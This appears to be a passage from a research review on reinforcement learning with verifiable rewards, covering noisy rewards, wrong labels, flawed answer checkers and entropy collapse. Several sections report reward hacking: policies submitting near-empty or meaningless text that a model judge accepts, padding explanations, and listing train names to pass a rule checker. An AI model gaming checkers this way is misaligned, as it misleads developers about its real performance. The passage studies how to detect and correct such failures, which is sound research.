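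They tested this by training Qwen2.5-3B with GRPO on 10,239 Python problems. After running each program against its tests, they reversed some of the pass/fail results at random, separately for each rollout. The table gives the average accuracy on new problems over five runs per setting. Before training, the model's accuracy was about 12.8%.

| $J$ | Right answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted | Accuracy after training | Change in points |
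|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% | +8.0 |
| 0.7 | 10% | 20% | 18.6% | +5.8 |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 16.0% | +3.2 |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 14.6% | +1.8 |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% | +0.6 |
| −0.1 | 50% | 60% | 0.2% | −12.6 |

Accuracy rose when $J$ was positive and barely changed when it was zero. The runs ended after 1,410 steps, when those with more reward errors still had lower accuracy. Rad and colleagues leave open whether all the runs would have reached the same accuracy with more training, and these results can't settle it.

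The two settings with $J = 0.3$ suggest that accepting wrong answers is worse than rejecting right ones. Rad and colleagues link this to their formulas for late training, but those formulas imply the opposite. In them, the remaining error shrinks in proportion to $1/t^2$ if the checker never rejects a right answer, and only $1/t$ if it sometimes does. The standard deviation of the rewards is a better explanation. At 13% accuracy, it is about 0.19 for the checker that only rejects right answers and 0.44 for the one that only accepts wrong ones. Dividing by it makes the training signal from the first checker more than twice as strong early in training, though this advantage may not last.

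The last row fits the equation poorly. A $J$ of −0.1 should produce a slow decline, but accuracy fell almost to zero. Rad and colleagues suspect that responses grew past the length limit and automatically received no reward, which would have pushed $J$ even lower.

Errors in the rewards lower the accuracy a model finally reaches when training includes GRPO's penalty for drifting from the reference model. Learning stops when the penalty balances the effect of the rewards, and errors weaken that effect, so the balance comes at a lower accuracy. For example, if the reference model is right 30% of the time and perfect rewards would raise that to 90% despite the penalty, solving Rad and colleagues' equation with 40% of verdicts reversed gives a final accuracy of about 54%. More training would not raise it.

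This may explain some of the largest reported losses. El Mansouri and colleagues, whose results Gupta and Joshi summarise, reversed verdicts independently, and each model lost between 0.2 and 30.7 points. They used a drift penalty, a fixed number of passes through the data and no clipping. Restoring clipping in a short test recovered about 6 points.

### Flipped rewards and wrong answer keys

The equation assumes that errors affect each rollout independently. But a wrong reference answer affects every rollout for its question in the same way. The next table compares designs that researchers have used, each applied at a rate of 40%. The fourth row assumes that half of the model's wrong answers match the new label.

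| Error | Reward for a right answer | Reward for a wrong answer | $J$ on affected questions | Average $J$ over all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each verdict reversed with 40% probability | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| All verdicts reversed on 40% of questions | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0.2 |
| Label replaced by an answer the model never gives | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Label replaced by the model's favourite wrong answer | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.4 |
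| "Wrong" label that is in fact right | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1.0 |

The average $J$ matters because the model uses the same parameters for every question, so training on correctly labelled questions also improves its answers to the rest. If it learned each question separately, it would learn the wrong answers in the second and fourth rows, however many other questions had correct labels. The average is a rough guide because questions also differ in how large an update they produce.

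Two ways of adding reward errors can affect training differently even when their average $J$ is similar. Plesner and colleagues, also summarised by Gupta and Joshi, trained models on programming problems. When they reversed all the rewards in up to 15% of groups, the best validation reward stayed within 2 points of the clean run. Reversing 10% of individual rewards lowered it by 3.0 to 4.7 points, although the average $J$ was higher (0.8 against 0.7).

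Groups in which every answer is wrong may explain this. They normally have no effect on training, and flipping all their rewards together doesn't change that. But if each reward has a separate 10% chance of being flipped, there is a 57% chance that at least one answer in a group of eight wrong ones is rewarded by mistake. If exactly one is rewarded, it gets as much credit as a lone correct answer would.

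### Learning with 40% of the rewards reversed

Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) concluded in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit* that language models are very robust to reward errors. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics with PPO and reversed the rewards for a share of the questions. According to Gupta and Joshi, the model's MATH-500 score rose from 4.8% to 72.0% with rewards reversed for 40% of the questions, compared with 75.9% with correct rewards. At 50% the model learned nothing, as expected when the average $J$ is zero. However, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30%, where the average $J$ is still 0.4.

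Lv and colleagues also tested a spurious reward, which ignores the answer and gives credit for phrases typical of reasoning, such as "First, I need to". Qwen2.5-7B peaked at over 70%, about as high as with strict checking. This result weakens the case for robustness, because it means that reaching 72% with 40% of the rewards reversed doesn't show that the model learned much from which answers were right. The failure at 50% suggests only that the rewards must consistently reinforce some useful behavior.

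Lv and colleagues also added phrase rewards to the scores of an error-prone reward model, to make up for good responses it had scored too low, and reported better results on open-ended tasks. But a flawed solution can contain the same phrases as a sound one and earn the same added reward.

### Wrong labels that were right

Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, reject the claim that training is robust to reward errors. They object that Lv and colleagues' random flips don't resemble the errors of a rule-based checker, which marks the same answer the same way every time. They also sampled 20 of the supposedly wrong labels that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had produced for *Spurious Rewards* and found that eight were right. Some had been marked wrong because the answer key listed only one of several valid answers, and others because the checker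 didn't recognise an equivalent form.

To clean the set, they had GPT-5 Pro list every valid answer to each problem, then used a symbolic checker and a GPT-5 judge to compare the labels with these lists. A final manual check of 100 results found no errors. The procedure removed 16.4% of the labels and left 12,769 problems whose labels were almost certainly wrong.

Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on these labels alone left it 9.0 points behind clean training on MATH-500, 10.0 behind on AIME and 8.5 behind on AMC. The MATH-500 gap in *Spurious Rewards* had been 5.0 points, so the hidden right labels had probably made wrong ones look less harmful. The model trained on wrong labels still improved on MATH-500. It did about as well as, or somewhat worse than, a model rewarded only for putting its answer in a box, as one would expect if it had learned mainly the format.

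When Zhu and Kang mixed wrong and correct labels, the average loss grew from 1.5 points at 10% wrong labels to 9.8 points at 100%. They conclude that no level is safe. The 1.5-point loss could be due to chance, because Hou's repeated runs differed by up to 1.8 points, but the steady increase with the share of wrong labels is harder to explain that way. Training only on wrong labels also narrowed the range of problems the model could solve. The trained model beat the base model when each had one attempt per problem, but scored up to 6.1 points lower when each had several.

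Random labels did more damage. When every problem's label was a random whole number from 1 to 1,000, the model ended 6.7 to 27.8 points below where it had started. A label that the model never gives as an answer should have no effect, but over thousands of rollouts some wrong answers will match their labels by accident. Each match then receives a very large advantage, and there are no correctly labelled problems to counteract it. Zhu and Kang did not test this explanation.

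Human errors in the training data also hurt performance. Zhu and Kang took 600 examples from BIRD, a collection of questions paired with database queries, and found that 372 of the reference queries were wrong. Five models with 32 to 685 billion parameters scored 5.7 to 12.1 points lower after training on the original queries than on corrected ones. Zhu and Kang used a test set that other researchers had already corrected, so errors in the test are unlikely to explain the gap.

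### Wrong answers the model already gives

In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen and Llama models on up to 2,048 problems that each model could solve only some of the time. They replaced some of the correct labels with the wrong answer that the model gave most often. With up to 30% wrong labels, most results stayed close to those from training on correct labels. Qwen models kept improving on mathematics and science even with 70% wrong labels. Llama models on the same subjects, and Qwen models on unfamiliar graph puzzles, got worse when 50% or more of the labels were wrong.

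These results conflict less with Zhu and Kang's than the two papers' conclusions suggest. Both teams used the model's own wrong answers as labels. In Zhu and Kang's experiments, training with 10% wrong labels lowered scores by an average of 1.5 points, and a model trained with 50% wrong labels scored only a little over 3 points lower on MATH-500. Rahman and colleagues could fairly describe models with drops of that size as performing close to those trained on clean labels.

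Gupta and Joshi argue that Zhu and Kang's results conflict with Lv and colleagues' because one study used random flips and the other used the model's own errors. This probably explains only part of the conflict. Judged by average $J$, reversing all rewards on 40% of questions should do more harm than replacing 40% of labels with a wrong answer the model often gives. The small loss Lv and colleagues found may have more to do with how easily Qwen2.5-7B reaches 70% on MATH-500 under almost any helpful reward.

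In *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) directly compare "inactive" wrong labels, which the model never produces, with "active" ones, which it does. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 800 problems. The inactive labels were strings the model was unlikely to write, and the active ones were wrong answers from its current rollouts. The table gives average scores on six mathematics benchmarks, where the model scored 24.8 before this training.

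| Wrong labels | Inactive | Active |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44.5 | 38.2 |
| 30% | 38.7 | 37.0 |
| 50% | 36.1 | 35.5 |
| 70% | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| 90% | 36.2 | 21.7 |

Active labels did worse at every level, but they left the model below its starting point only at 90%. This roughly fits the average $J$, which reaches zero at 67% wrong labels if half of the model's wrong answers match the wrong label, and at 80% if a quarter do. Inactive labels never make the average negative.

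In the inactive column, the score hardly changed between 50% and 90% wrong labels, although the number of correctly labelled problems fell from 400 to 80. Much of the gain over the untrained model evidently needs very few correct labels. Similarly, a single training example was enough in *Spurious Rewards*. The drop of almost 6 points between 10% and 30% wrong labels is also larger than one would expect from losing 160 usable problems.

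Yang and colleagues found that early in training, accuracy rose equally fast on problems with correct and with wrong labels, and only later did the second group fall behind. They explain this by transfer between problems. If an update from a correctly labelled problem helps the others with strength $\gamma$, and $G_c$ and $G_n$ are the average sizes of the advantages on correctly and wrongly labelled problems, right answers gain ground as long as the share of wrong labels stays below

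$$\rho_c = \frac{\gamma G_c}{\gamma G_c + G_n}.$$

When advantages are equal in size, the highest tolerable error rate is 50% under full transfer ($\gamma = 1$) and 33% at half strength ($\gamma = 0.5$). This limit depends on the model as well as the labels, so no single figure applies to all models.

### Why models differ

When a question's label is wrong, every rewarded response has a wrong answer, so its reasoning contains an error or does not support the answer. A model can earn those rewards consistently only by learning to produce the wrong answer.

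In Rahman and colleagues' experiments, Llama models' training reward on mathematics rose almost equally fast whatever the share of wrong labels, which suggests that they were memorising the label for each problem. Qwen's training reward was lower when more labels were wrong. The researchers also used a language model to judge whether correct answers in mathematics followed from the reasoning before them, and fewer of Llama's did than Qwen's. They call this property faithfulness and argue that it predicts which models can learn from poor rewards.

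They tested the idea by preparing several versions of Llama3.2-3B before reinforcement learning. Some were trained on 43,500 worked solutions with the full reasoning, and others on the same problems with only the final solutions. Some were first trained on about 52 billion tokens of mathematical text. With 70% wrong labels, the version trained on both the extra text and the full reasoning improved the most. Full reasoning without the extra text did not help meaningfully at that error rate, although it did when the labels were correct but scarce. The preparation raised both faithfulness and tolerance of errors, but it also taught the model more mathematics, so the experiment does not isolate faithfulness as the cause.

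Model families differ, so an error rate that is tolerable when training one may not be tolerable when training another. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model.

### Correcting the rewards or the labels

If the error rates are known, replacing the reward $r$ with $(r-\mathrm{FPR})/J$ makes it average 1 for right answers and 0 for wrong ones. At $J = 0.2$ this also multiplies the noise by five. GRPO would cancel the correction, because it subtracts the group mean and divides by the standard deviation, which undoes any shift or rescaling of the rewards. Gupta and Joshi note that the published methods therefore apply their corrections after this normalization.

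Such corrections assume the same error rates on every question, but with wrong labels the rates differ between questions. Zhu and Kang gave one of these methods the true share of wrong labels, and it still did not reliably beat plain GRPO. Knowing that half of the labels are wrong doesn't identify which half, and the update points the wrong way on those questions. Four other variants of GRPO, including Dr. GRPO and DAPO, brought no consistent gain either.

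Yang and colleagues instead try to find and replace the wrong labels during training. After a few passes through the data, their method replaces a problem's label with the model's most common answer if that answer's share of the rollouts has been rising and it was also the most common answer in earlier passes. With 50% active wrong labels, this raised the average score from 35.5 to 41.9, and over 90% of the adopted answers were right. With 90%, it raised the score only from 21.7 to 25.1, about the level of the untrained model. The method relies on the right answer becoming more common by itself, which happens only while correct labels still dominate the updates.

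## What happens when the answer checker accepts wrong answers?

Random errors in the rewards slow training, but they don't steer a policy toward any particular wrong answer, because all wrong answers are equally likely to be rewarded. Real checkers, however, tend to repeat the same mistake on the same output. If a checker accepts a particular wrong answer, training can teach the policy to produce it. The measured reward then rises while the policy gets no better at the task, which is known as reward hacking.

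### Rules that reject right answers

A rule-based checker is a program that finds the final answer in a response, usually in the box that the prompt asks for, and compares it with the reference answer. The simplest checkers compare the two as strings of characters. Better ones convert both into mathematical expressions and test whether they are equal, so 0.5 matches 1/2. A right answer fails if the rules don't cover its form, but a wrong answer rarely passes, because it would have to turn into the same expression as the reference.

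In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) measured how often three widely used answer-checking programs accepted wrong answers and rejected right ones. They used GPT-4o to label whether each response matched the reference answer, and its labels agreed closely with those of two people on 1,000 examples. The table shows the share of a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model's right answers that each program accepted.

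| Checker | MATH | Skywork-OR1 (harder mathematics) | WebInstruct-Verified (general science) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VERL, mainly string matching | 92% | 78% | 35% |
| Qwen-Math | 95% | 86% | 58% |
| Hugging Face | 95% | 88% | 47% |

At least 98% of the answers that these programs accepted were right. But they also rejected some right answers, such as 45° where the reference was $\pi/4$, and a formula written out in full where the reference used the symbol for a binomial coefficient. They rejected more right answers from stronger models than from weaker ones, as stronger models solve harder problems with more complicated answers.

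### Models that accept wrong answers

A language model can recognise that 45° equals $\pi/4$ without a rule for it. Huang and colleagues therefore tested a hybrid checker, in which a model reviews only the answers that the Hugging Face program rejects. With a small, 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model as the reviewer, the share of right answers accepted on Skywork-OR1 rose from 87.7% to 90.3%. However, the share of accepted answers that were wrong also rose, from 1.2% to 4.6%, because the model was right only about half the time when it overruled the program.

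Accepting the extra answers still helped in training. Qwen2.5-7B averaged 57.3% on six mathematics benchmarks when trained with the hybrid checker and 55.0% when trained with the rules alone.

Model judges can be much less reliable when the task is longer than a single answer. In *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026), agents operated simulated phone apps and a checker judged their actions. In a test on 450 hand-labelled attempts, 47% of the attempts that a model judge accepted were wrong. This fell to 1% with a checker that compared fixed details such as identifiers exactly and used a model only for free text.

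### Reward without accuracy

Huang and colleagues next fine-tuned the small reviewer on about 20,000 examples of correct judgements. It became better at judging a fixed set of answers, and they expected it to improve training too. For about 450 iterations, the policy's reward stayed close to the score that GPT-4o gave the same kind of responses. Then the reward jumped but GPT-4o's score did not, and towards the end of the run that score fell steeply. The policy had learned to submit almost empty or meaningless text, which the reviewer accepted.

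The next table compares the best scores from runs with this reviewer and with a different fine-tuned model called general-verifier.

| Model added to the rules | Mathematics, trained on DeepScaleR | Mathematics, trained on Skywork-OR1 | Science (GPQA-Diamond) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.0 | 58.7 | 41.4 |
| general-verifier | 57.0 | 60.6 | 45.0 |
| Exploited reviewer | 55.6 | 55.5 | 35.9 |

The first result for the exploited reviewer looks harmless only because it comes from the best point in the run, before the collapse.

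Tests of the checkers on fixed examples did not predict which one the policy would exploit. Huang and colleagues paired 471 problems with 13 kinds of deceptive or meaningless answers. The fine-tuned checker accepted 29.5% of the nearly empty answers and 10.6% of the meaningless ones. Before fine-tuning, the same model had accepted 23.6% and 20.8%, yet the policy trained with it did not exploit it. Huang and colleagues suspect that their policies were too weak to find its flaws. These averages may also hide the more important fact of whether a particular text passes on nearly every problem.

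The most robust checker Huang and colleagues tested, xVerify, gives its verdict without first writing out its reasoning. The 3-billion-parameter version accepted at most about 1% of each main kind of deceptive answer. In the one training run that used it, the reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's score. They recommend such checkers because these write no intermediate text that a deceptive answer could influence, but xVerify also differed from the exploited checker in size and training data.

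### Why a repeatable error is different

Suppose a policy gets the right answer half the time when it works through a problem, and the checker accepts an empty response 80% of the time. Working through the problem earns an average reward of 0.5 and submitting nothing earns 0.8, so training favours the empty response when the policy samples both.

A checker that wrongly accepts empty responses may rarely receive one. If the policy writes an empty response 0.1% of the time, a group of 16 rollouts has a 1.6% chance ($1 - 0.999^{16}$) of containing at least one. The checker's weakness has no direct effect on the other groups. But when an empty response to a hard problem is the only one accepted in its group, GRPO gives it an advantage of +3.87.

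Large batches make rare outputs more likely to appear. Huang and colleagues sampled 8,192 rollouts per batch, which would include about eight empty responses if each had a probability of 0.1%. Even an output with a probability of one in a million would appear about four times in 450 batches. The policy may also improve before it learns the exploit. Once working through the problem succeeds more than 80% of the time, it is a better choice than the empty response.

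The measure $J$, which predicted how training responds to random errors, gives little warning here. At the start of this example, the checker accepts nearly every right answer and almost none of the wrong answers the policy writes, so $J$ is 0.998. If empty responses grow to 90% of the output, $J$ falls to 0.24, the acceptance rate rises from 50% to 77%, and accuracy falls from 50% to 5%. $J$ stays positive throughout because a right answer still earns more on average than an empty one. But the policy can't ensure that its attempts are right, so attempting the problem earns less on average than leaving the response empty.

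In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), Egashira and colleagues introduced repeatable errors into the checker for a simple task. The errors delayed training, stalled it or made it collapse, depending on which outputs the checker wrongly accepted or rejected. Neither the overall error rate nor $J$ predicted which would happen.

### When correctness falls as reward rises

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, work out when this happens under gradient flow, an idealised form of training that follows the exact gradient in infinitely small steps. They assume that the checker never rejects a right answer. Let $p$ be the share of responses that the checker accepts, and $q$ the share of those accepted responses that are wrong. The share of right answers is $p(1-q)$, and it changes at the rate

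$$(1-q)\,\dot p \;-\; p\,\dot q,$$

where a dot means the rate of change over training. The first term is what the policy gains from having more responses accepted. The second is what it loses as accepted responses shift towards wrong ones. Correctness falls when the loss is larger, and since training maximises $p$ alone, it does nothing to prevent this.

Whether $q$ grows depends on how the three kinds of response are related inside the model. Let $s_G$, $s_H$ and $s_N$ be the directions in which a small change to the parameters most increases the log-probability of right answers, accepted wrong answers and rejected answers. Moya and colleagues show that $q$ grows exactly when

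$$(s_H - s_G)\cdot(s_G - s_N) \;+\; q\,\lVert s_H - s_G\rVert^2 \;>\; 0.$$

The second term is never negative and increases with $q$, so accepted errors reinforce themselves more strongly as they become more common. The first term is positive if the changes that favour right answers over rejected ones also favour accepted errors over right answers. It can also be negative, and if it outweighs the second term, training reduces the share of accepted errors.

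In a small simulation, how correctness changed depended on the share of accepted responses that were wrong at the start. At 10%, reward and correctness both rose. At 30%, correctness rose and then fell, and at 50% it fell throughout.

They then trained Qwen2-0.5B to replace the digits in a sequence according to given rules. The checker looked only at the last two digits, and each prompt included a hint in which only those two digits were correct. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the checker accepted 99.4% of the model's answers to test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct. The checker was easy to exploit because the hint supplied a wrong answer that it would accept, and earlier fine-tuning had taught the model to give such answers. The experiment therefore shows how far training can amplify an exploit the model already knows, but it doesn't measure how often a model would discover one.

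Moya and colleagues also prove that no method can detect wrongly accepted answers from the training record alone. The record contains prompts, responses and the checker's verdicts, and it would be identical whether or not some accepted answers were wrong. To detect these errors, developers need separate information about correctness, like the GPT-4o scores in Huang and colleagues' study.

Such information can also correct the training. Moya and colleagues checked some or all of the accepted answers and added an update that makes the known errors less probable. They first removed the part of that update that would change how fast the reward grows. The same model then reached 97.2% correctness when they checked every accepted answer and 95.2% when they checked a quarter of them.

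### Errors shared across prompts

A shortcut that earns a reward on one prompt can still become rarer because it fails on others, as with striking out digits in fractions. In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) study how the number of prompts on which the checker accepts the same wrong answer affects whether a shortcut becomes more or less common.

Suppose a fraction $u$ of prompts accept it and the average reward on every prompt is $V$. The wrong answer then has an advantage of $1-V$ where the checker accepts it and $-V$ elsewhere. If the policy gives it equally often on all prompts and they influence each other equally, the average is

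$$u(1-V) - (1-u)V = u - V.$$

If the checker accepts a particular wrong answer on 30% of prompts, the model tends to give that answer more often while the average reward is 0.2, and less often once the average passes 0.3. In practice, prompts where the model gives the wrong answer more often have more weight. Other effects in the full calculation can be just as large.

Li and colleagues trained a network on 64 multiplication problems with a checker that accepted some wrong answers. The network had about 100,000 parameters, small enough that they could calculate the probability of every answer exactly. They varied how many problems accepted the same wrong answer but kept the number of wrong answers accepted per problem constant. Before training, about 13% of accepted answers were wrong. When each wrong answer was accepted on only one problem, that share fell to 2.5% after training, and accuracy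 was 97.4%. When the same wrong answer was accepted on all of them, the share rose to 16.0%, and accuracy was 84.0%.

The rise from 13% to 16% is within the uncertainty of ten runs, and one run accounts for much of it. The contrast was far greater with GRPO, where the wrong share fell by 10 percentage points in the first case and rose by 66 in the second. When the researchers gave each problem its own copy of the network, the difference between the two cases almost disappeared, which is strong evidence that shared parameters cause it.

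The researchers also compared two repairs to the checker that removed equal numbers of accepted errors. Removing the error shared by all problems led to higher accuracy than removing the scattered errors, by 8 points at one learning rate and 38 at a higher one. The reward stayed above 0.97 in every case, so it did not show which repair was better. The direction of some effects also depended on the learning rate. For this reason, and because the researchers planted the wrong answers in advance, the size of these effects may be very different in a full language model.

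### Labels in place of a rule

*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) describes an exploit that works on every problem of a given type. In each problem, a model is given several trains, some eastbound and some westbound, and has to find a general rule that explains the direction, such as "a train is eastbound if it carries a red car". The checker applies the rule to the same trains and accepts it if it gets every direction right. A model can therefore pass by listing the eastbound trains by name instead of finding a general rule.

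To detect this, they rename all the trains and cars and apply the model's answer again. A real rule still works after the renaming, while a list of the old names fails. GPT-5 models and Olmo 3, which had been through RLVR, sometimes gave such lists, but GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and the Ministral models, which had not been through it, never did. The lists became more common on harder tasks and with more reasoning. GPT-5-mini produced none at low effort, 32 at medium and 84 at high. Some answers were lists disguised as rules, which named a particular car from each train.

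The model families differ in many ways besides RLVR, so this comparison cannot identify the cause. Helff and colleagues therefore trained two copies of the same base model, changing only the checker. With the original checker, a gap appeared midway through training between the checker's reward and the score after renaming, and it kept growing. When the renaming test supplied the reward, the gap stayed near zero. This is good evidence that the weak checker caused the exploit, although it comes from one type of task.

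### Lenient and strict errors

Studies of reward hacking usually lack an exact measure of the reward the model should have earned. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) introduces a task where this reward can be computed exactly. A set of access rules allows or blocks an action based on ten features, such as the user's role, and the model must explain the decision by citing the features responsible. There are only 124,416 combinations of feature values, so a program can find every minimal set of features that is enough to determine the decision. The true reward is high when the model cites the relevant features and leaves out the others.

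The researchers trained a four-billion-parameter model on this exact reward and on several flawed versions of it. The model's true score before training was 0.731.

| Reward used in training | True score after training |
|---|---|
| Exact | 0.838 and 0.905 |
| Lenient: are the cited features enough to settle the decision? | 0.667 and 0.639 |
| Lenient: do the cited features include the relevant ones? | 0.692 |
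| Random errors in reading 5% of features | 0.821 |
| Random errors in reading 15% of features | 0.678 and 0.648 |
| Random errors in reading 30% of features | 0.641 |
| Decision only | 0.714 |

Neither lenient reward penalised irrelevant features, so the model learned to pad its explanations, for example by citing eight features when three determined the decision. In the first lenient run, the reported score reached 0.940 while the true score fell to 0.667. On balance, the random errors made explanations look worse than they were. The reward that checked only the decision soon gave every rollout the maximum score, so the model learned nothing about its reasons in 137 of the 150 training steps.

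Arunkumar and colleagues conclude that lenient errors did 2.3 times as much damage as strict ones. They calculate this figure by dividing the damage by how often the flawed reward prefers the worse of two explanations, and by the share of training steps in which rollouts received different rewards. Before these adjustments, the lenient runs lost about 0.18 to 0.23 relative to the exact reward, and the runs with 15% or 30% random errors lost 0.19 to 0.23. The lenient rewards come out worse after adjustment partly because they did similar damage in fewer steps where rewards differed.

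In a second set of runs with different software, the ratio was 3.2, with an uncertainty range of 1.0 to 10.5. The lenient reward for sufficient features lowered the true score in all ten of those runs, though by less than 0.1 each time. The direction of the effect is therefore better established than its size. Another practical disadvantage of lenient errors is that the reported score rises while the model gets worse. With strict errors, the model's true score was higher than its reported score.

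### Inherited or amplified errors

Some researchers think developers can tolerate most checker errors. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), the programming study by Plesner and colleagues, varied how often the checker rejected right programs and accepted wrong ones. With both rates at 5%, the model passed an average of 89.2% of unit tests at its best point, and with both at 30% it passed 86.9%. But the errors were random, so the model had no repeatable mistake to exploit. Even with both rates at 50%, when the verdicts carried no information, the model reached 78.1%, which means that much of the score did not depend on accurate rewards. Each setting was also tested with only one random seed.

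*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) provides stronger evidence for this view because the errors were real and repeatable. Zhang trained a 1.5-billion-parameter coding model on 250 short Python tasks. One version was rewarded for passing the tasks' original tests, about three per task, and the other for passing a different set of about a hundred. The weak original tests inflated the training reward by 8.4 percentage points, but on new tasks the two versions differed by only 0.2 points. Zhang had specified the comparison in advance, and the data make a true gap of more than 0.75 points unlikely.

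Wrong programs that passed the weak tests were as common at the start of training as later, and the models already wrote them before training. Zhang concludes that training probably selected existing errors and did not teach the model to exploit the tests. About half of these programs were clearly wrong, while the rest included cases where the stricter tests were at fault. Two other small models gave similar results. The main runs lasted only 400 steps, but these errors also did not increase when Zhang continued training to 800 steps.

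Theory supports inheritance under one condition. If training includes a penalty for drifting from the reference model and reaches the best possible balance between penalty and reward, the final policy is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{R(y)/\beta},$$

where $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. Every accepted answer to a prompt is multiplied by the same factor, so right and wrong ones keep their original proportions. Li and colleagues use this as their baseline and show that ordinary training departs from it, because it takes gradient steps on shared parameters, often with little or no penalty.

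Zhang may have studied a different kind of error from Huang and colleagues and Helff and colleagues. A faulty program that passes the tests for one task fails those for others, so training is unlikely to spread it. Meaningless text that a model judge accepts, or a list of labels in place of a rule, can work on many prompts. This difference would explain why Zhang found no growth while the other two groups did, but nobody has tested the explanation on full-sized language models.

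Training can only reinforce outputs that the policy already produces at least occasionally, so finding an accepted error in the untrained model does not show which view is right. The two views differ on whether training increases that error's share of the accepted answers to the same prompt, so researchers need to measure the share prompt by prompt. In Li and colleagues' multiplication task, the overall share of wrong answers among accepted ones would rise by almost 6 percentage points even under pure inheritance, where each prompt's share stays the same, because training raises acceptance most on prompts where more of the accepted answers are wrong.

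A decisive experiment would train a full-sized model for longer than Zhang did, score every rollout with an independent check, and vary the number of prompts on which the checker accepts the same wrong answer. Li and colleagues propose a first step that would take fewer resources: using Zhang's published rollouts to estimate how widely the checker accepts each of the model's habitual errors.

Developers can also look for such errors before training. Zhang sampled 16 programs per task from the untrained model and counted those that passed the weak tests but failed the stricter ones. This count predicted well which tasks would later reward wrong programs (rank correlation 0.80). *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) proposes testing the checker directly with many generated inputs, which can also expose faults that the untrained model would rarely trigger.

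## Does training lock in the first strategies that succeed?

Training can reinforce only the solutions that the model samples. When one strategy reaches the correct answer, the update makes that strategy more likely. The model then samples the alternatives less often, so they have fewer chances to be reinforced. A flawed strategy that often reaches the correct answer can therefore become dominant before the model has sampled a sound, more reliable one often enough for training to favor it.

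Researchers track this narrowing through the policy's entropy, which measures how spread out its choices are. At one position in a response, it is

$$H = -\sum_v \pi_\theta(v)\log\pi_\theta(v),$$

where the sum runs over every token $v$ that the policy could write next. If the policy chooses evenly between two tokens, $H$ is 0.69. With a 95–5 split it is 0.20, and with a certain choice it is 0. The policy's entropy is the average over all positions in its responses.

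In *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained eleven base models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters without trying to preserve entropy. On average, 73% of the fall in entropy and 76% of the gain in performance came in the first 200 of 2,400 gradient steps. Researchers call this rapid early fall in entropy "entropy collapse".

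### A common guess and a rare derivation

Suppose a policy guesses a formula from small cases in 95% of its rollouts and derives it properly in the other 5%. Guesses succeed 60% of the time and derivations 90%. The average reward is 0.615, so before GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the expected advantage is −0.015 for guessing and +0.285 for deriving, and the expected update favours deriving.

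However, 66% of groups of eight ($0.95^8$) contain no derivation. Every rollout in such a group guesses, and the advantages add up to zero, so the update doesn't change how often the policy guesses, leaving aside clipping and length corrections. It does shift probability from failed guesses to successful ones. The policy therefore trains on guesses in almost every group, but on derivations in only about a third of them.

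In a simple model of this process, one parameter sets the log-odds that the policy derives the formula rather than guessing, and another sets the log-odds that a guess succeeds. Derivations succeed a fixed 90% of the time. Under the plain policy gradient, the parameter for guess success at first changes 16 times as fast as the one for choosing to derive. By the time guesses also succeed 90% of the time, the share of derivations has risen only from 5% to about 5.3%. After that, guessing has the higher expected advantage, so the updates make derivations rarer.

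This calculation uses the exact expected update, so sampling more rollouts would not change the result. Groups of 32 rollouts would miss the derivation only 19% of the time, so they would give a less noisy estimate of the same slow change.

Once guessing gives the correct answer to every training prompt, groups that contain only guesses have no variation in reward, so they do not change the policy. A group can still change the policy if it contains a failed derivation, but that update makes derivations rarer. If derivations also become fully reliable, learning stops with the policy still guessing about 95% of the time, even if guessing would often fail on new problems.

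### When an update lowers entropy

Cui and colleagues derived a formula for how an update changes entropy. They assume that the policy has a separate adjustable score for each choice in each context. For the plain policy gradient with learning rate $\eta$, the change is approximately

$$\Delta H \approx -\eta\,\operatorname{Cov}\big(\log\pi(a),\; \pi(a)A(a)\big),$$

where $a$ is a possible choice, $A(a)$ is its advantage, and the covariance is over choices sampled from the policy. The covariance is positive when likely choices also tend to have higher advantages, and entropy then falls. When a rare choice has the higher advantage, entropy rises.

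In the example, the rare derivation has the higher advantage, so the entropy of the choice between guessing and deriving rises slightly. Among guesses, the successful ones are already more common, so training concentrates on them and entropy falls. The policy's overall entropy rises or falls depending on which effect is larger. When Cui and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO, the average covariance stayed positive throughout, and its curve closely resembled that of the entropy loss. The covariance was larger on easy problems, where the model's most likely responses were correct more often.

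Hao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR*, tested whether the covariance predicts entropy changes at individual tokens. On three models, its correlation with the measured changes was between about 0 and 0.05. They attribute the weak correlation to the assumption that entropy is the same for all prompts in a batch. Their own formula, which also accounts for clipping and the entropy at each position, had correlations between 0.39 and 0.42. In that formula, the direction of the change depends on the sign of the advantage and on whether the token's probability is above or below $e^{-H}$.

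| Token | Positive advantage | Negative advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Likely (above $e^{-H}$) | Entropy falls | Entropy rises |
| Rare (below $e^{-H}$) | Entropy rises | Entropy falls |

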